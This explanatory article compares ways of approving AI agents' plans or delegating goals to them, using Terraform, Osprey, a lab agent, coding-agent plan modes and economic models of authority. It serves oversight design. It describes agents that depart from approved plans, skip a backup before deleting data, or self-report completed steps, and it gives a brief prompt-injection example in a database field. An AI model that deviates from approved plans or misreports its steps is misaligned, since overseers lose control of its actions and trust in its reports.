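# Approving an AI Agent's Plan or Delegating a Goal to It

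## What it means to approve a plan or delegate a goal

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, so that what the model writes can change something outside the conversation. For example, an agent can delete a database record rather than only explain how to do it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model together with three other things: the surrounding software, or "harness", which supplies the tools, memory, permissions and stopping rules; the environment in which the actions take effect; and the person or institution that grants the authority to act. Because the permissions come from the harness, a weak model can have broader credentials than a strong one. Someone therefore has to decide how much an agent may do without asking, since its capability doesn't determine that.

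A user can ask an agent for a concrete plan and approve it before anything happens, or state the result wanted and leave the steps to the agent. The choice matters more than it did a year or two ago because agents can finish much longer jobs, so one approval can cover hours of what would be skilled human work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In that record, GPT-5 (added in August 2025) succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast and getting harder to measure.

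These hours measure the difficulty of the task, not the agent's running time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a job that takes a person a full working day might take an agent a couple of hours, leaving less time to step in. Zhu and Cai caution that the figure also doesn't show how long an agent can safely run unattended; success half the time is well below what most deployments need.

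### Four places for the human decision

Suppose a company wants an agent to remove inactive customer accounts from its database. Under *goal delegation* the person states the result wanted, and the agent chooses and carries out the steps without asking first. The whole instruction might be one line:

> Remove the inactive customer accounts from the database.

The agent then decides what "inactive" means, whether to keep a copy, and whether to delete the accounts or just disable them. The person learns of these decisions afterwards, if at all.

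Under *plan approval* the agent writes out its intended steps, and nothing happens until a person accepts, edits or rejects them. Several coding agents offer this as a "plan mode". For the same job the plan might run:

1. Select every account with no login in the past 24 months.
2. Drop from the selection any account with an unpaid invoice.
3. Export the selected accounts to a backup file.
4. Delete the selected accounts from the customer table.
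5. Write a report that lists each deleted account.

A reader who knows the business can now object that 24 months is too short, or add a step. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes a working system of this type at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator. The software generates the complete plan before it calls any tool. With planning mode on, operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything affects the accelerator.

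*Action approval* moves the decision down to the single act: the agent asks permission for each command or each payment. A good deal depends on what the request shows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) criticises the bare question "allow this action?", because the person cannot see what authority they are lending, and recommends that the request display the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced it and the scope of the task. For one account that could look like this:

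> To remove inactive accounts, I am requesting approval to delete account 20817 from the live customer table. The login log shows that the last login was on 3 March 2024. The deletion would affect the customer's name, address, and order history. You can allow it, refuse it, or stop the task.

If 412 accounts qualify and the agent asks before deleting each one, the person must answer 412 requests. At ten seconds each, that takes a little over an hour, and few people will read the three-hundredth request as carefully as the third. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that requests that come too often, or under time pressure, can make the review worse, a problem often called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls it impossible for people to approve each action as chains of actions grow longer. That claim is too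 strong for 412 deletions, but it seems right for a job of many thousands of commands.

In *bounded delegation* the person approves limits, and the agent chooses its own steps inside them. The company might set these:

- Tools: read the customer, invoice and login tables; delete from the customer table only.
- Targets: accounts with no login in the past 24 months.
- Budget: at most 500 deletions and one hour of running time.
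- Forbidden: deleting an account that has an unpaid invoice or no backup copy.

The agent may now work in batches, check invoices before or after logins, and retry what fails. The limits overlap with the plan, and a person who kept adding limits would eventually have more or less written a plan.

Writers on agents use different names for these arrangements, and sometimes use the same word for different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. Its "approver" can set conditions beforehand, and the agent comes back only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs an approval. This role mixes bounded delegation with action approval and doesn't include reviewing a plan. Joint planning belongs to a different role, the "collaborator". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how software developers supervise their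 agents, separates setting limits in advance from planning together. It also adds watching the agent while it runs and checking its output afterwards, both of which can accompany any of the four arrangements.

The arrangements can also be combined. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the degree of autonomy as a harness setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. The accelerator software, for example, has a separate rule for operations that write to the control system, in addition to the review of the plan. The facility's policy requires explicit human approval for these operations, while analyses that only read data run without side effects.

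### How much a plan settles

Plans differ in how much detail they give, and a person who approves a plan with very little detail has in effect delegated a goal. The five steps above omit an important detail, which accounts the agent will delete. A list of the 412 record numbers would supply it. A plan that consisted of "find the inactive accounts, delete the inactive accounts, report back" would specify almost nothing beyond the one-line goal.

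The level of detail a reviewer sees determines which mistakes they can catch. Suppose the agent means to select accounts with no login for 24 months but writes a database query for 24 weeks. Step 1 of the plan would read the same, so the reviewer couldn't catch the error however carefully they read the five steps. They probably would catch it if they saw a list of several thousand names instead of 412. They might also notice from the list that the company's largest client, which orders through a sales representative and never logs in, is about to be removed.

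More detailed plans also have drawbacks. Someone has to read them, and the agent must query the database to produce the list, so it does part of the work before approval. That part is harmless here because it only reads data. The list can also go out of date. "No login in the past 24 months" will still be a sensible rule next week, but some of the 412 names may no longer fit it. Approving a plan and delegating a goal therefore differ in degree, and a company that says "we approve the agent's plans" reveals little about its oversight unless it also says how detailed the plans are.

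### Two ways to build the agent

Whether there is a plan to approve depends on how the agent works. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the *plan-then-execute* design. A planner, usually a strong language model, receives the objective and returns a structured plan, which can be a numbered list, a machine-readable file, or a graph showing which steps depend on which. An executor then carries out one step at a time, calling the tools each step requires. The executor can be a smaller model or a few lines of ordinary code that map each step to a command. A designer can insert a verifier between the planner and the executor to check the plan before execution begins, and in plan approval a person fills this role.

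The agent finishes the plan before it reads any outside data, which improves security. If a customer has typed "also delete account 1" into an address field, that text cannot change the plan's sequence of steps. It can still corrupt the data that passes from one step to the next, as Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge.

The *reactive loop*, widely known as ReAct (for "reason and act"), produces no such document. The model writes a short thought about what to do next, takes one action, reads the result, and uses it to write the next thought. On the customer database, it might query the login log and get 430 accounts, notice that some have unpaid invoices, look up which ones, exclude those 18, and start deleting the remaining 412. If a deletion then fails because an open order still refers to the account, the agent checks the order table, a step nobody had written down beforehand. With a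 purely reactive agent, a person can approve only the goal, the limits or each action as it comes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the reactive loop for exploratory work, where each result determines the next step, and plan-then-execute for well-defined tasks with a known set of tools. Del Rosario and colleagues say that planning first saves money, since the expensive model runs once or a few times instead of at every step, and that it often improves reasoning. They support the claim about reasoning by citing LangChain, a company that makes agent software, and by drawing an analogy with prompting models to think step by step, so that claim is better read as a design rationale than as a measured result.

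Many systems are hybrids, with an overall plan and a reactive loop inside each step. The reviewer sees a step such as "delete the selected accounts", and the loop works out the commands. In a looser hybrid, the harness gives the finished plan to a reactive agent as text. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, point out that nothing then enforces the plan. The agent has it as context but can still react to whatever it meets, and on three of their four benchmarks fewer than half of the runs kept to the declared structure. The person who approves a plan may not be able to tell whether the agent has to follow it or has only read it.

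Replanning makes the approval even harder to interpret. An early failure can invalidate everything after it, so most practical designs let the agent revise the remaining steps based on what has happened so far. Suppose the backup in step 3 fails because the disk is full. The agent might remove older backups to free some space, copy the customer data to another server, or decide that the backup was optional. The person approved a backup followed by a deletion, and it is unclear whether that approval also covers copying customer data to a different machine.

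If an approved plan has to change, the agent can return with the revised plan and wait, which keeps the approval meaningful but requires someone to be there. It can carry on with whatever new steps serve the goal, in which case the person has delegated a goal and may not know it. Or it can replan freely within limits the person set at the start. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes a common mechanism that would suit a compromise, in which the agent runs on its own until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, makes it stop and ask. A change to an approved plan could be another such signal. Under any of these rules, a consent screen at the start is not enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that effective oversight also needs a way to withdraw permission during the work and a control point that can block a command.

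### Four criteria and three failures

Four criteria help in comparing the arrangements. *Auditability* is how well a person can establish afterwards what they authorised, what the agent did, and where the two differ. Del Rosario and colleagues call the upfront plan a clear, auditable artifact of the agent's intent, which is fair, but an audit must also cover what the agent did. To find out why account 20817 is missing, a person needs the approved plan, a record of the commands, and ideally a record of what the agent had read when it chose them.

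*Predictability* is how well a person can tell before execution what the agent will do. *Throughput* is the amount of acceptable work finished per unit of time and of human attention. If an agent deletes 412 accounts in four minutes, thirty of them wrongly, those thirty don't count toward its throughput. Needing an hour of a manager's clicking also lowers throughput, because the manager's attention is scarcer than computer time.

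*Plan fidelity* is how closely the agent's actions match the approved plan. Oota and colleagues measure it in two parts. Plan adherence is whether the agent's actions complete the plan's steps, and plan-order faithfulness is whether the steps happen in the declared order. They take plan adherence, along with plan quality, from the evaluation framework in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025). Order matters because an agent that deletes the accounts before exporting the selection to a backup file has completed all five steps but produced an empty backup. Fidelity also limits how well the agent's actions can be predicted, since even a very detailed plan is no guide to them if the agent does not follow it.

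An agent can faithfully follow a bad plan. Oota and colleagues separate a plan that suits the task badly from a plan that the agent does not follow, and note that one cannot distinguish the two from the final success rate. A third kind of failure can arise as time passes, and the database example can illustrate all three.

A person might approve a bad plan. The five steps treat a missing login as a sign of inactivity, so they wrongly count the large client that orders through a sales representative as inactive. The agent does exactly what it proposed, and the fault lies in the plan and in the person's review of it.

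An agent may not follow a good plan. If the export in step 3 fails, the agent might skip it and delete 412 accounts in step 4 without a copy. Software that blocks step 4 until step 3 has succeeded would prevent this, and a log would at least show the omission. Reviewing the plan more carefully would not help, because the plan itself was sound.

The agent may also follow a good plan after circumstances have changed. Suppose the person approves the list of 412 on Friday and the agent runs on Monday. Over the weekend, nine of those customers come back after getting a reminder email. The agent deletes them anyway because they are on the approved list. If the person had approved the 24-month rule instead, an agent that applied it to Monday's data would have spared all nine, but the rule alone would not have alerted anyone to the large client.

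The remedies conflict. Software that holds the agent to the approved steps prevents it from skipping the backup, but also ensures that the nine returning customers lose their accounts. Freedom to replan can save those accounts, but it also lets the agent skip the backup. A reviewer who compares the plan with the log will find a departure in both cases and must work out which one was an improvement.

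## Workflow automation: approving a fixed plan

Engineers were approving machine-written plans well before language models could act as agents. One widely used tool for this is HashiCorp's Terraform. An engineer writes a configuration describing the servers, storage and networks a company should have. Terraform works out what it must create, change or delete, lists those changes, and waits for approval. This is about as strict as plan approval gets, which makes it a useful standard for agents. The evidence is mostly documentation, though, which shows what a design allows and forbids but not how often reviewers caught mistakes. Measuring that would require records of the plans people rejected and why.

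### How Terraform's saved plan works

Terraform first reads the current state of the resources it manages. It then compares them with the configuration and proposes actions to make them match it, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. Terraform has not changed anything at this point. For each resource, the plan shows an action, such as "create" or "delete", and the values before and after.

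Some of these actions would surprise the person who asked for them. In an example in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the user changes one input, a secret key, and the resulting plan reads "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Terraform can't update that resource in place, so it deletes it and makes a new one. The resource in the example is only a randomly generated name. If it were a database, the engineer would learn from the plan, before applying it, that a small edit to a setting would delete the database.

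The engineer can save the plan to a file, which contains a snapshot of the configuration, the inputs, Terraform's prior record of the infrastructure, and the versions of Terraform and its plug-ins. Any secrets among the inputs are stored in plain text, so a team has to guard the file as carefully as its passwords. A colleague can print the file in readable form, and software can check it. HashiCorp's hosted service tests each plan against rules the organisation has written, according to HashiCorp's *The CLI-driven remote run workflow*. A failed rule can block the run, although a user can override some rules by typing "override".

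To carry out the plan, someone passes the file to the apply command. Terraform doesn't prompt for confirmation, because it treats passing the file as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. The user can't add planning options at this stage, since the file already contains the decisions those options would affect. Terraform locks its record so that no other run can interfere, makes the listed changes in dependency order, and updates the record.

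Terraform also rejects some plans. According to a reply to kansberry's forum question, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each new version of Terraform's record gets a higher serial number, and all versions share an identifier. The plan file contains both, and both must exactly match the latest record. If a colleague has applied another change since the review, the serial numbers differ and Terraform stops. Changed software dependencies can also invalidate a plan. Satish B (2026), in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply*, reported a pipeline that failed because the plan was created with a different set of dependencies than the current configuration.

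### What the approval leaves open

Terraform can't determine some values until it applies the plan. Cloud Posse, a company that publishes Terraform components, gives the example of a new server that will sit behind a load balancer. The server has no address until it exists, so the plan shows "(known after apply)" instead, and the engineer approves the change without seeing the address.

HashiCorp's design document *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* limits how values left unknown in a plan can be filled in. Once the missing values are available, Terraform has the plug-in plan the resource again and compares the two plans. Values shown in the first plan must be identical in the second, but those left unknown can be anything of the right type, which may mean any text. Terraform also stops with an error if the second plan turns an update into a deletion and re-creation.

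Because of that last rule, a plug-in's plan has to list every change that might happen, and an apply can make fewer changes than the plan lists. Spacelift's *Plan Shows Changes That Are Not Applied* describes a plan that lists four changes and an apply that makes one. Listing too many changes is safer for a reviewer than listing too few, but it makes the plan harder to read closely.

After each change, Terraform compares the result with the plan again, and HashiCorp warns plug-in authors that a mismatch produces an error. The plug-in has already made the change by then, so the comparison can report a mismatch but not prevent it. According to the design document, plug-ins built with the original development kit are exempt from some of these errors.

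The staleness test can also miss changes, because it compares the plan with Terraform's record and doesn't check the cloud itself. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* includes an exercise in which readers save a plan to put a file in a storage bucket, delete the bucket by hand, and then apply the plan. The record hasn't changed, so Terraform goes ahead until Amazon's servers reply that the bucket doesn't exist. That failure is harmless. But if the plan had been to delete a server, and a colleague had moved a live service onto that server since the review, the record would look the same. Terraform could then delete the server under an approval that no longer made sense, much as the agent in the customer database deleted the nine customers who had come back over the weekend.

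The test can also be too strict. A reply in the forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out that a command that edits only the record will make a plan stale, even if the infrastructure has not changed.

An apply can also fail halfway, for instance because of a network fault or a limit on the customer's account. Terraform then logs the error, records the changes it completed, and exits without undoing them. The engineer has to fix the cause and approve a new plan, and until then the company may have a half-built system that no one intended.

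Other weaknesses come from the process around the tool. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* notes that Terraform can't detect whether the credentials used for the apply reach the same account as those used for the plan. It also recommends letting only one plan await approval at a time, so that an approval can't go to the wrong plan. Many teams review a plan alongside a proposed code change, then generate a fresh plan when they merge the change. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* warns that the two plans may differ, so those teams need to review the new one.

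The software can also have bugs. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes two Terraform releases in which an apply could skip the planned changes, report success, and empty Terraform's record of everything it managed.

### CloudFormation change sets

AWS CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for the same job, calls its plan a "change set". The engineer submits a new template, and CloudFormation lists the resources it would add, modify or remove, but makes no changes until someone executes the change set. For each modification, the list shows whether CloudFormation will replace the resource, or marks the replacement "conditional" if it depends on a value that isn't available yet. The unavailable value is the same problem as "known after apply", but at least the reviewer sees a warning beside the resource that might be replaced.

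An ordinary change set compares the new template with the one last deployed, so it won't show changes somebody made by hand. Terraform handles this better because it normally reads the live resources first, and in November 2025 AWS added a "drift-aware" change set that also takes them into account. Executing a change set deletes the others waiting for the same group of resources, so nobody can use an old approval. Unlike Terraform, CloudFormation by default tries to return the resources to their previous state if an update fails. According to AWS's user guide, a change set doesn't show whether the update will succeed.

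### What makes an approval binding

An approval is binding if the software can do only what the person accepted. Judging by these two tools, that requires four things.

One kind of fixed plan is a complete list of changes. A person who approves it delegates any details it leaves out. Terraform makes these gaps fairly clear by marking them, and it restricts what can fill them. It can produce such a list only because someone has already written a configuration that fully describes the desired end state. That person made most of the choices that required judgement when writing the configuration, and working out the changes needed to reach that state is routine. An agent with a one-line goal has to make those choices itself, and some of them depend on what it finds along the way.

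Another is a deterministic executor, a program that takes the same actions whenever it gets the same plan and the same responses from the systems it calls. When the bucket is missing, Terraform doesn't look for another one. It also can't obey instructions hidden in the data. If a language model carries out the plan, the plan becomes a forecast of what the model will do, and the accuracy of that forecast has to be measured.

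The approval also needs a staleness check as close as possible to the moment of action. Terraform's example shows why it matters what the check compares. A check against the software's own record catches changes a colleague made with the same tool but misses changes made outside it.

Finally, the plan must be stored, and the executor must read from that stored record. Otherwise, the executor may run a different plan from the one the reviewer approved. AWS's guidance for people building agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, adds that the log should include who approved, when, and what the reviewer saw. This makes the approval auditable, though a log alone doesn't ensure that the executor follows the approved plan.

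None of the four makes the plan a good one, and they have a drawback. A binding plan can't adapt, so every surprise goes back to a person. That is acceptable when a company changes its servers a few times a day, but it would be impractical when an agent is debugging a program, because nearly every step brings a surprise.

### LangGraph and Osprey

Pausing an agent for approval is easy. LangGraph, an open-source library for building agents, has an "interrupt" function that stops the program, saves its state, and sends a question to a person. The program resumes from the saved state when the person answers, even if that is days later. This gives the developer a stored record, but the developer still has to meet the other three conditions, which are easy to get wrong.

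A system can unintentionally execute a different plan from the one a person approved. For example, when LangGraph resumes after an interrupt, it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning. If the model drafts the plan in the same step as the pause for approval, it drafts the plan again after the person approves it, and the new draft may differ. Developers can avoid this by having the model draft the plan in an earlier step and saving it.

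Osprey, the system in use at the Advanced Light Source, builds on these interrupts. As Hellert and colleagues describe it, Osprey shows the plan as structured data and saves the full session state while the operator decides. An operator turns plan review on with a short command. When plan review is off, the agent still writes a complete plan but doesn't stop to show it. The facility's separate approval for control actions still applies.

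Even with review on, the list of steps leaves out important details. In the paper's tutorial example, an agent has to find underperforming turbines on a wind farm. The fifth of its six steps is an analysis for which a language model will devise a method and write Python code, and neither exists when the operator approves the plan. In the accelerator example, the agent took one request and planned and ran an experiment that moved magnetic devices through their range while measuring the size of the beam. It generated the control script along the way, so the operator approved the writing of a script before there was any code to review.

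When a plan contains a value that isn't known yet, Terraform restricts the value in advance, whereas Osprey waits until it is known and then requests a second approval. For example, Osprey can pause before running generated code and show the code to a person. This suits agents better, because restricting a value's type to "Python script" would not assure anyone that the script is safe to run. But it requires an operator who is still present and can read Python.

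Osprey can also replan after an error, but Hellert and colleagues don't specify whether the revised plan goes back to the operator. The separate approval for control actions limits the damage that a revision the operator hasn't seen could do to the accelerator, but it gives less protection to an operator who wants to know which data went into an analysis. The paper shows that the arrangement works in a running control room on at least one multi-step experiment, but it gives no figures on how often operators edited or rejected a plan.

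### A laboratory agent inside fixed limits

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that comes closer to Terraform's strictness by dropping the fixed list of steps. The agent chooses which chemical samples to measure on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components. The samples were in 28 small wells on a plate, most of them testing a different recipe for making a dye.

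Before the campaign, the agent drafts an approval card listing the wells it may measure, the objective, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections (an injection is one run of one sample). A researcher approves or denies the card. Approval is a bounded delegation, with limits written as precisely as a plan, and within them the agent can, without asking, pick the order, interpret the results and decide which wells to repeat.

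The agent can't reach the instrument directly. Each time it submits a well, ordinary software checks that the campaign is active, that the card allows the well, that the budget isn't exhausted and that the method is the approved one. The software also checks that nobody else is using the instrument and that its queue has room. The model can still make odd choices, but only those that pass these deterministic checks take effect. The staleness check is better than Terraform's because it tests the current state of the equipment before every action.

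The throughput was good. The agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted nearly eight and a half hours. If the agent had asked about each injection, somebody would have had to stay up to answer, or the instrument would have sat idle.

The software refused or deferred 12 requests out of the 465 tool calls in the main log. Most of the 12 were duplicates or scheduling conflicts. Three repeated an identical call, three were for wells already in the queue, and others came when an instrument was busy or the queue was full. Only one clearly concerned authority. The agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had enabled it to act, then posted its request in the shared project room and waited. It never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed its budget, so the campaign didn't really test those limits.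 No one used the emergency stop.

The weakness was on the human side. About 20 minutes after approving the card, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the stored record, outside the approval step. The change was sensible and the agent stayed within the new limit, but the gate was now enforcing a limit that had never appeared on an approved card. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. Terraform would have required a new plan. It seems likely that people will work around the approval step in any system that lacks a convenient way to amend an approval.

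The card also didn't cover eleven injections the agent made before the campaign. These went through a separate route for single runs, which the researcher opens with a general switch. A person auditing the work from the card alone would miss them.

Simulated campaigns on the same data suggest that a limit affects how an agent searches, as well as how much it can do. With tighter budgets, the agent typically measured the best recipe at about its seventh injection. With a budget of 28, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best recipe at the 21st. The larger budget was tried in only one run, so the result may not hold up. If it does, a person who sets a generous limit to be safe will also get a slower search, which the approval card wouldn't lead them to expect.

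### Plan modes in coding agents

Most people will have encountered plan approval in coding agents, where it is much less binding than in Terraform. In plan mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can read files and explore the project but is not supposed to edit the source. It then presents a plan. In early 2026, accepting the plan ended plan mode, and the user chose whether Claude Code should make the file edits that followed automatically or ask about each one.

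So approving the plan changes the agent's permissions but doesn't limit them to what the plan describes. If the plan mentions two files and the user has chosen automatic edits, the agent can edit a third file in the project without a prompt. The plan stays in the conversation, where the model can read it and will usually try to follow it, but no program checks each edit against the plan. This is the looser hybrid that Oota and colleagues warned about.

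OpenAI's Codex separates the two matters more visibly. A "sandbox" setting determines which files the agent's commands can write to and whether they can use the network, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask to go further. Neither setting comes from the plan. Codex can also show a checklist of steps on screen, but the model ticks off the items, so a tick is the agent's report that it did the step.

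Unlike Terraform's plans, these plans usually describe an approach and name some files without listing every edit, and they have no deterministic executor, since the model that wrote the plan also carries it out. Claude Code does have a small staleness check, in that its editing tool won't write to a file that has changed since the model last read it. This protects a colleague's work in that file, but it doesn't detect whether the plan as a whole has become pointless. The stored record is better, because most projects use version control, which preserves the exact difference between the old code and the new. A reviewer can compare that difference with the plan before the change goes into use.

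Accepting all file edits after approving a plan is often good enough for source code, because a person can still discard the edits. It is much riskier when the same session can run commands that delete data or send messages. AWS says a reviewer may approve a routine operation once for future use, but it recommends tying each approval to a particular command or resource and advises against approving a whole type of operation. Accepting all file edits on the basis of a plan is that kind of broad approval, even if version control makes it excusable.

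For some jobs, a team can make its approval of a coding agent's work binding by changing what it asks the agent to produce. If the agent writes Terraform configuration, a person can review the saved plan and a pipeline can apply it, so the agent never needs the credentials. For the customer database, the equivalent would be a script that lists the 412 record numbers and rechecks each account's last login just before deleting the account. The reviewer could read the whole list and spot the large client, and the login check would keep the script from deleting the accounts of the nine customers who returned over the weekend.

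## Economic theory of approval and delegation

Software can hold an AI agent to an approved plan, but the value of the approval depends on the judgement of the person who gave it. Economists have studied this problem inside firms for decades. In their models, a *principal*, such as a manager or a board, has the right to decide. An *agent* works for the principal, knows more about the options, and has slightly different goals. These agents are people, whom a principal can motivate or discourage, so applying the results to software requires some care.

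### Why an uninformed reviewer accepts the proposal

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In their model, several possible projects look identical at first. At least one would be very bad for each party, so neither wants to pick blindly. The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth b to the agent. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's choice suits the principal. Likewise, the agent gets βb on average from the principal's favourite.

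Both can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E, at a cost g(E), and the agent succeeds with probability e, at a cost h(e). If the principal keeps formal authority, the payoffs are:

> Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)
>
> Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − h(e)

An informed principal picks the option they prefer. If the principal is uninformed but the agent has learned something, the agent makes a proposal and the principal accepts it. Accepting is rational because the proposal is worth αB on average, and the alternatives are doing nothing or guessing. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal formally approves the decision.

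If the principal delegates formal authority, an informed agent simply goes ahead:

> Principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g(E)
>
> Agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − h(e)

If efforts are the same in both cases, the principal's two payoffs differ by Ee(1 − α)B. The right to decide therefore matters only when both sides are informed and they disagree. If E is zero, the difference is zero, so a manager who can't tell a good database plan from a bad one gets the same result from approving the agent's plans as from delegating the goal, apart from the time spent approving.

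Keeping authority, however, discourages the agent's initiative, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. The agent raises e until the marginal cost equals (1 − E)b when the principal has authority, and (1 − βE)b when the agent has it. The second amount is larger whenever β is below 1, so the agent investigates more under delegation. Delegation also makes the principal investigate less, which adds to the loss of control.

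As an invented example, let B be 100, α and β both 0.8, the principal's effort cost 100E² and the agent's 0.7be². If the principal keeps authority, the efforts settle at E = 0.3 and e = 0.5, and the principal's payoff is 30 + 28 − 9 = 49. Delegating would lower that payoff to 46 if neither changed their effort. But under delegation the agent works harder (e = 0.6) and the principal works less (E = 0.2), so the payoff is 48 + 8 − 4 = 52. With α and β at 0.5, the principal does better by keeping authority, with a payoff of about 37 rather than 36.

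Other results from Aghion and Tirole also apply to reviewing plans. A principal with too many decisions to make has little time to learn about each one and ends up endorsing proposals that an informed principal would have refused. Urgency has a similar effect. A principal who already knows a subject well, so that E is high without special effort, should keep the decision. Once E is at least as large as α, the agent's initiative is no longer worth having.

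If the agent can supply evidence that the principal can verify, even an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the worst outcome. In the customer database example, a manager who can't read the deletion query could still insist on seeing that the backup opens and contains 412 accounts.

Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can later stop or reverse the work at a cost, so the principal steps in only when the stakes exceed that cost. The agent has more initiative than under prior approval, and the principal has more control than under full delegation. Letting a coding agent edit files under version control resembles this arrangement.

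### Advice, vetoes and full delegation

A reviewer who can edit any part of an agent's plan is taking advice, since they don't have to keep what the agent wrote, while a reviewer who can only accept or reject the plan has a veto. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares both arrangements with full delegation when the agent already has the information and both sides know the agent's bias. It finds that delegation is better for the principal than advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

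The result for the veto is counterintuitive, so an example helps. Suppose a manager has to rent between 0 and 100 servers, and every number is equally likely to be the right one. The agent knows the right number but always wants ten more, and the manager knows about this bias. For both of them, the loss is the square of the miss, so large misses are much worse than small ones. This is the standard setting of a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Below, the "typical miss" is the square root of the manager's average squared miss.

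| Arrangement | Servers rented | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides alone | 50 | 28.9 |
| Manager takes the agent's advice | 15 or 65 | 17.6 |
| Manager can veto, and a veto leaves the current 40 in place | 40, 80, or ten too many | 12.4 |
| Agent decides | Always ten too many | 10.0 |
| Agent decides, with a cap of 90 | Ten too many, up to 90 | 9.3 |

Advice does badly because the manager can't trust a precise figure. If the manager subtracted ten from the agent's number to correct for its bias, the agent would add another ten. The agent can credibly convey only whether the right number is below or above 30, so the manager rents either 15 or 65. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains that Dessein's result holds because a biased agent distorts its report far more than it would distort the decision if left to decide.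 In the server example, delegation beats deciding alone until the agent's bias reaches about 29 servers, while advice becomes worthless at 25.

The veto fails for a related reason. Suppose the right number is 38 and the agent honestly asks for 48. The manager infers that the right number is 38, sees that the current 40 is closer to it than 48 is, and rejects the request. The manager would reject any honest request between 40 and 60. An agent who expects this, and who knows the company needs 55, will ask for 80. The agent makes the same request whenever the need is between 50 and 70, and the manager accepts it because, on average over that range, 80 is no worse than 40. The veto helps when the need is between 30 and 50, because the company then stays at 40, but this gain is smaller than the loss when the need is between 50 and 70.

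*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's condition for this kind of case. If the decision runs from 0 to 1 and a rejection leads to a default decision d₀, full delegation is better than a veto whenever the bias is at most (1 − d₀)/3. With the current 40 servers as the default, this limit is 20 servers. Above it, the veto is better for a principal who isn't too averse to risk.

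Mylovanov's contribution is to let the principal choose the default. If a rejection meant renting 90 servers, the manager would accept any request below 90, because each is closer to the right number than 90 is, and the agent would gain nothing by asking for more. This gives the same result as the cap of 90, the best arrangement in the table. Mylovanov proves that a veto with a well-chosen default can match any fixed set of permitted decisions, provided that the agent doesn't lean high when the right decision is low and lean low when it is high. In software, rejecting a plan normally means that nothing happens. That default is convenient and usually safe, but few people will have chosen it for its effect on what the agent proposes.

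The veto does better in other models. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, finds that a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the agent from proposing low-quality projects and such projects are common enough. Because the benefit comes from deterring these proposals, a count of rejected plans would understate it.

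The type of decision also matters. In *Accept or Reject*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) find that when the choice is yes or no, an uninformed principal who takes the agent's recommendation gets the same outcome as one who delegates. This agrees with Aghion and Tirole's result for an uninformed principal, and of the results here it is probably the closest to the situation of a person who clicks "approve" on a plan they can't assess.

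### Choosing what to forbid

The cap of 90 servers is a simple case of bounded delegation. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) works out how to set such limits when the options differ in more than size. The principal fixes a set of permitted projects in advance, and the agent implements whichever permitted project it likes best. The principal can check what the chosen project is like but can't see which others the agent could have chosen. A company that sets limits for an AI agent is in much the same position, as is a reviewer who sees one plan but not the alternatives.

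In the 2008 version of the paper, each project gives the agent a payoff of u and the principal a payoff of v + wu, where w is the weight the principal puts on the agent's interests. The number of available projects is random. An obvious rule would permit every project that benefits the principal, meaning any with v + wu above zero. Armstrong and Vickers show that this is too lenient whenever the agent sometimes has a choice. The best rule permits a project only if v is at least some threshold r(u), which satisfies:

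> r(u) + wu = the principal's expected payoff from the agent's next-best permitted project

The right-hand side is zero if the agent has no other permitted project. At the boundary, the principal is indifferent between allowing a project and having the agent take its next permitted choice. A project with a higher u appeals more to the agent and is more likely to displace one that is better for the principal, so the gap between the best rule and the obvious one widens as u rises.

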